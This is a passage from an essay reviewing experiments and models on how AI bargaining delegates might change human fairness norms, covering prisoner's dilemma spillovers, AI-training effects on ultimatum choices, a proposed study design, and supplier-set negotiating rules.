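The closest evidence for the third premise comes from *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025). In two studies with a total of 4,171 American adults, participants first played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner whom the researchers described as either a person or a bot. Every first partner was actually a script that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit for tat (copying the other player's previous move). Participants then played ten more rounds with a new partner, who was a real person.

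The table converts the reported odds ratios, which are hard to picture, into cooperation rates for someone who would otherwise have cooperated with the new partner 60% of the time.

| First partner | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| A supposed bot instead of a supposed person | 42% | 53% |
| Tit for tat instead of random choices | 82% | 74% |
| Always cooperated instead of random choices | 74% | 71% |

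People who had just played with a bot cooperated less with a human stranger, regardless of how the bot had behaved. The first partner's behavior also had an effect, which was about equally strong whether that partner was supposedly a person or a bot. Participants whose first partner always defected cooperated normally with the new partner at first, but less as the rounds went on.

The two studies paired people differently in the second phase. In the first study, both players had just had the same kind of partner, and the benefit of a cooperative first partner lasted. In the second, the researchers paired people at random, and the benefit faded within about five rounds. The studies weren't designed to test whether the pairing caused this difference, but it is a plausible explanation, because people soon adjust to partners who haven't shared their experience and have less to adjust to when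 everyone has. Whether norms change may therefore depend on how many people use delegates as well as on how delegates affect each user.

Part of the effect in the first study may have come from suspicion, because participants who had played with a bot were more likely to doubt that their next partner was real. That difference disappeared in the second study, where the effect was smaller but still clear. Before play began, participants in the second study reported less empathy for a bot than for a person, which explained some of their later behavior.

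Unlike delegates, these bots earned money for nobody. People are more generous to a machine when a person receives its earnings, so dealing with delegates might do less harm. No group skipped the first phase, so the results could mean either that playing with a bot makes people less cooperative or that playing with a person makes them more cooperative. The comparison between bots and people fits a customer who haggles with a shop's delegate instead of a shopkeeper. It doesn't fit someone who sends a delegate and waits for the result, because they interact with neither a person nor a bot.

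Harrell and Traeger also cite an experiment in which people who had dealt with an unfair algorithm became less willing to punish an unfair person afterwards. This reluctance would weaken one of the ways people maintain norms. But the experiment had no fair algorithm for comparison, so any contact with a machine might have had the same effect.

### People who taught an AI to be fair

Other experiments found that dealing with AI made people stricter about fairness. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had participants respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half supposedly from people and half from an AI. Some participants were told that their answers would train an AI to play the game.

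In the first experiment, with 213 people, those who thought they were training an AI refused more offers of $3 or less than those who didn't. They also expected to face that AI in a later session, so they might have been trying to get better offers for themselves. The second experiment tested this by telling one group that only other people would face the AI. That group refused unfair offers about as often as the group that expected to face the AI themselves, and both refused more than people who weren't training an AI.

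Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 cost them 15 cents if the computer picked that round, and less than a cent on average. The experiments show that people will give up a small amount of money to make a machine fair, but they don't show that people would give up $300 on a car.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five further experiments in which participants could return for a second session, where their answers no longer trained an AI. Those who had trained one earlier still refused unfair offers more often. The researchers conclude that the new behavior had become a habit.

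The motive is less certain because the researchers didn't ask participants why they refused. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that the task may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought for what the AI would do later.

The third premise depends more on the habit people form than on their motive for forming it. A principal who trains a delegate by example, as the phone sellers did in de Melo's negotiation experiment, does something similar to what Treiman's participants did and might also become stricter. But Treiman's participants returned to the same game, and nobody tested whether they also became stricter with a landlord or a colleague. Neither they nor Harrell and Traeger's participants had bargained through a delegate before dealing with people directly, so the evidence for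 the third premise still comes only from similar situations.

### How to test the third premise

A direct test needs to measure how the same people bargain before and after using delegates. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* uses a suitable design to study how people learn attitudes to unfairness from each other. Participants responded to ultimatum offers from a series of strangers, went through a learning phase, and then responded to offers from strangers again.

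For delegates, the middle phase could last a month and involve real purchases. The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of five groups:

- Bargain in person with other people.
- Bargain in person with other people's delegates.
- Send a delegate and read all its messages.
- Send a delegate and see only the result.
- Don't bargain at all.

In the three groups with delegates, half the participants would deal with delegates that make and demand fair offers, and half with delegates that push for everything they can get.

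Everyone would then bargain in person with strangers, once immediately and again a month later. The researchers would record offers and refusals, and would pay participants for correctly guessing what most other people would offer, because a norm consists partly of what people expect from each other. Participants should respond to real offers as they receive them, since listing in advance which offers they would accept makes people stricter even without a delegate.

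The group that doesn't bargain would help explain any change. If people who see only their delegate's results become less fair than people who bargained in person, but no less fair than people who didn't bargain, the cause would be lost practice, and the delegate's conduct would have done no further harm. If they become less fair only after using an aggressive delegate, they would have learned from its conduct, which the supplier could change.

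In the last phase, some participants should meet strangers from their own group and others should meet people from different groups. If the changes last only among people with the same experience, norms will depend heavily on how widespread delegates are. The experiment would need about 400 people per group, or 2,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups. That is roughly the size of each of Harrell and Traeger's studies, though comparing fair and aggressive delegates within a group would take more people.

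### Could delegates make people fairer?

Some researchers argue that a few reliably fair machines could strengthen norms. Santos and colleagues modelled a population of 100 players in an ultimatum game played in groups of ten, where an offer succeeds if at least five of the nine responders accept it. Players mostly copy whoever earns more. When the researchers made 10% of the population agents that always make generous offers and refuse low ones, more than 80% of the population ended up behaving that way. The fixed agents gave others a fair strategy to copy, and their refusals made low offers fail more often.

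Santos and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they asked 400 people what they would offer a group and what they would accept. In groups of ten, people offered 26.5% of the money on average when one acceptance was enough, and 35.4% when every responder had to accept. This supports the idea that a greater risk of refusal leads to higher offers, but the experiment included no AI agents, so it doesn't show that people copy fair machines.

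Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, asked whether it is better for machines to make fair offers or to refuse unfair ones. Their model has 100 human proposers and 100 human responders, who keep their roles, as employers and job applicants usually do. Proposers offer either $5 or $1 out of $10. Adding AI agents that refuse $1 offers worked much better than adding agents that offer $5.

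When an AI proposer offers $5, a responder who accepts anything earns the same as a strict one, so generous machines give nobody a reason to refuse low offers. But machines that strictly refuse low offers make those offers risky. A proposer who offers $1 keeps $9 if the responder accepts and nothing if the responder refuses, so offering $5 pays better once more than about 44% of responders are strict.

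The number of machines needed to make people fair depends on how people learn. If people copy each other almost at random, a single strict agent eventually makes everyone fair, because people sometimes copy the agent but it never copies them. For the same reason, a single agent that always accepts low offers should make people less fair.

If people nearly always copy whoever earns more, the model needs about 58 strict agents. With that many, a $1 offer would still earn slightly more on average than a fair one ($5.70 compared with $5) if every human responder accepted it. Some people would also have to become strict, even though they would lose money at first, so the exact threshold should be treated with some caution.

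Song and colleagues then tried an AI proposer that offers $5 to strict responders and $1 to everyone else. When people copied the highest earners, about eight of these agents were enough to make everyone fair, because lenient responders could see that strict ones got better offers. A completely selfish delegate would make the same offers if it knew what each person would accept, so in the model it would also end up making everyone fair. Until then, the most lenient people would get the worst deals.

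This requires the AI to have perfect information about what each responder will accept, and people to see what others earn. Real customers usually can't see their neighbours' prices or instructions, so they may never discover that refusing is profitable. It is also unclear who would supply the strict machines. Each time a machine refuses, its principal loses a deal, while much of the benefit goes to strangers who receive better offers later. Individual customers have little reason to accept that loss, but a supplier could build strictness into every delegate it sells.

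### Who sets the norm?

Suppliers have already begun to draft rules of this kind. Anthropic, for example, has consulted law firms, as the Financial Times reported in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which summarises the report, the company wants to know how lawyers serve their clients while respecting fair outcomes, and is looking for "negotiating norms" for cases where its agents represent users with conflicting interests.

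According to The Insider, a Russian news site, the company is considering how hard an agent should push, how far it should trust other agents, and when it should consult its user. An agent has to trust others enough to avoid missing good deals, but not so easily that it falls for tricks. Anthropic declined to comment on the report.

Lawyers are a useful model because they must be loyal to a client but may not do everything the client wants. But many of those limits come from the law and the profession, not from the firms that employ lawyers. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* points out that, for now, the companies that build the agents write the rules. It compares the signed document Anthropic has considered to a mandate in French law, under which a representative may use only the powers the client has granted.

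Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that Anthropic's researchers looked at the rules for American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood their client. Such rules mainly protect the client, so a delegate could pass every test and still treat the other side badly.

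A supplier's decision would also have much wider effects than one person's, because a company that changes how its delegates treat insulting offers changes every customer's negotiations at once. The company might have commercial reasons to choose a fair default. In Anthropic's book-trading experiment, ruthless instructions hardly improved an agent's results, so fairness needn't cost customers much there. But in a market where tough bargaining gets better results, customers could switch to a more aggressive supplier.

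Even a supplier with good rules doesn't fully control the result. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, uses Thomas Hobbes's distinction between an actor and the author who authorises what the actor does. A principal authorises a delegate's bargain and so must stand by it. But when thousands of delegates deal with each other, they also settle on going prices and on what counts as a serious offer, and no principal has authorised those.

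Baronchelli supports this with an experiment that he and his colleagues ran on groups of language-model agents. Each agent earned a reward for choosing the same name as its partner. The groups soon agreed on a name, and a group could develop a strong preference for one even when the individual agents had none. A supplier that tested each agent separately would have missed this preference. Choosing a name is much simpler than bargaining, and the choice leaves nobody worse off. Still, the experiment shows that checking each delegate for fairness may not be enough to predict which norms a market of delegates will adopt.

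*Virtual Agent Economies*, from researchers at Google DeepMind, describes markets of agents by whether someone designed them on purpose and how permeable the boundary is between them and the human economy. The paper warns that the present course leads to a large, highly permeable market that nobody planned. A less permeable market would limit how far a price crash among agents could spread, but it might do less to contain norms, because people can pick up expectations just by seeing the deals their delegates make.

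Baronchelli prefers to divide the powers among several institutions, as financial markets do, rather than have a single authority write all the rules. If nothing changes, he expects an arrangement worse than a single authority, in which a few platforms each control their own agents tightly and nobody can settle disputes between them. His practical test is whether a person harmed by what many agents have done together can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

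Suppose that delegates from several suppliers come to treat half the asking price as a normal opening offer for a used bicycle, and that sellers' delegates routinely settle for a little more. No single negotiation breaks a rule. A seller can complain to the firm that supplied their delegate, but neither that firm nor any one buyer set the going rate.
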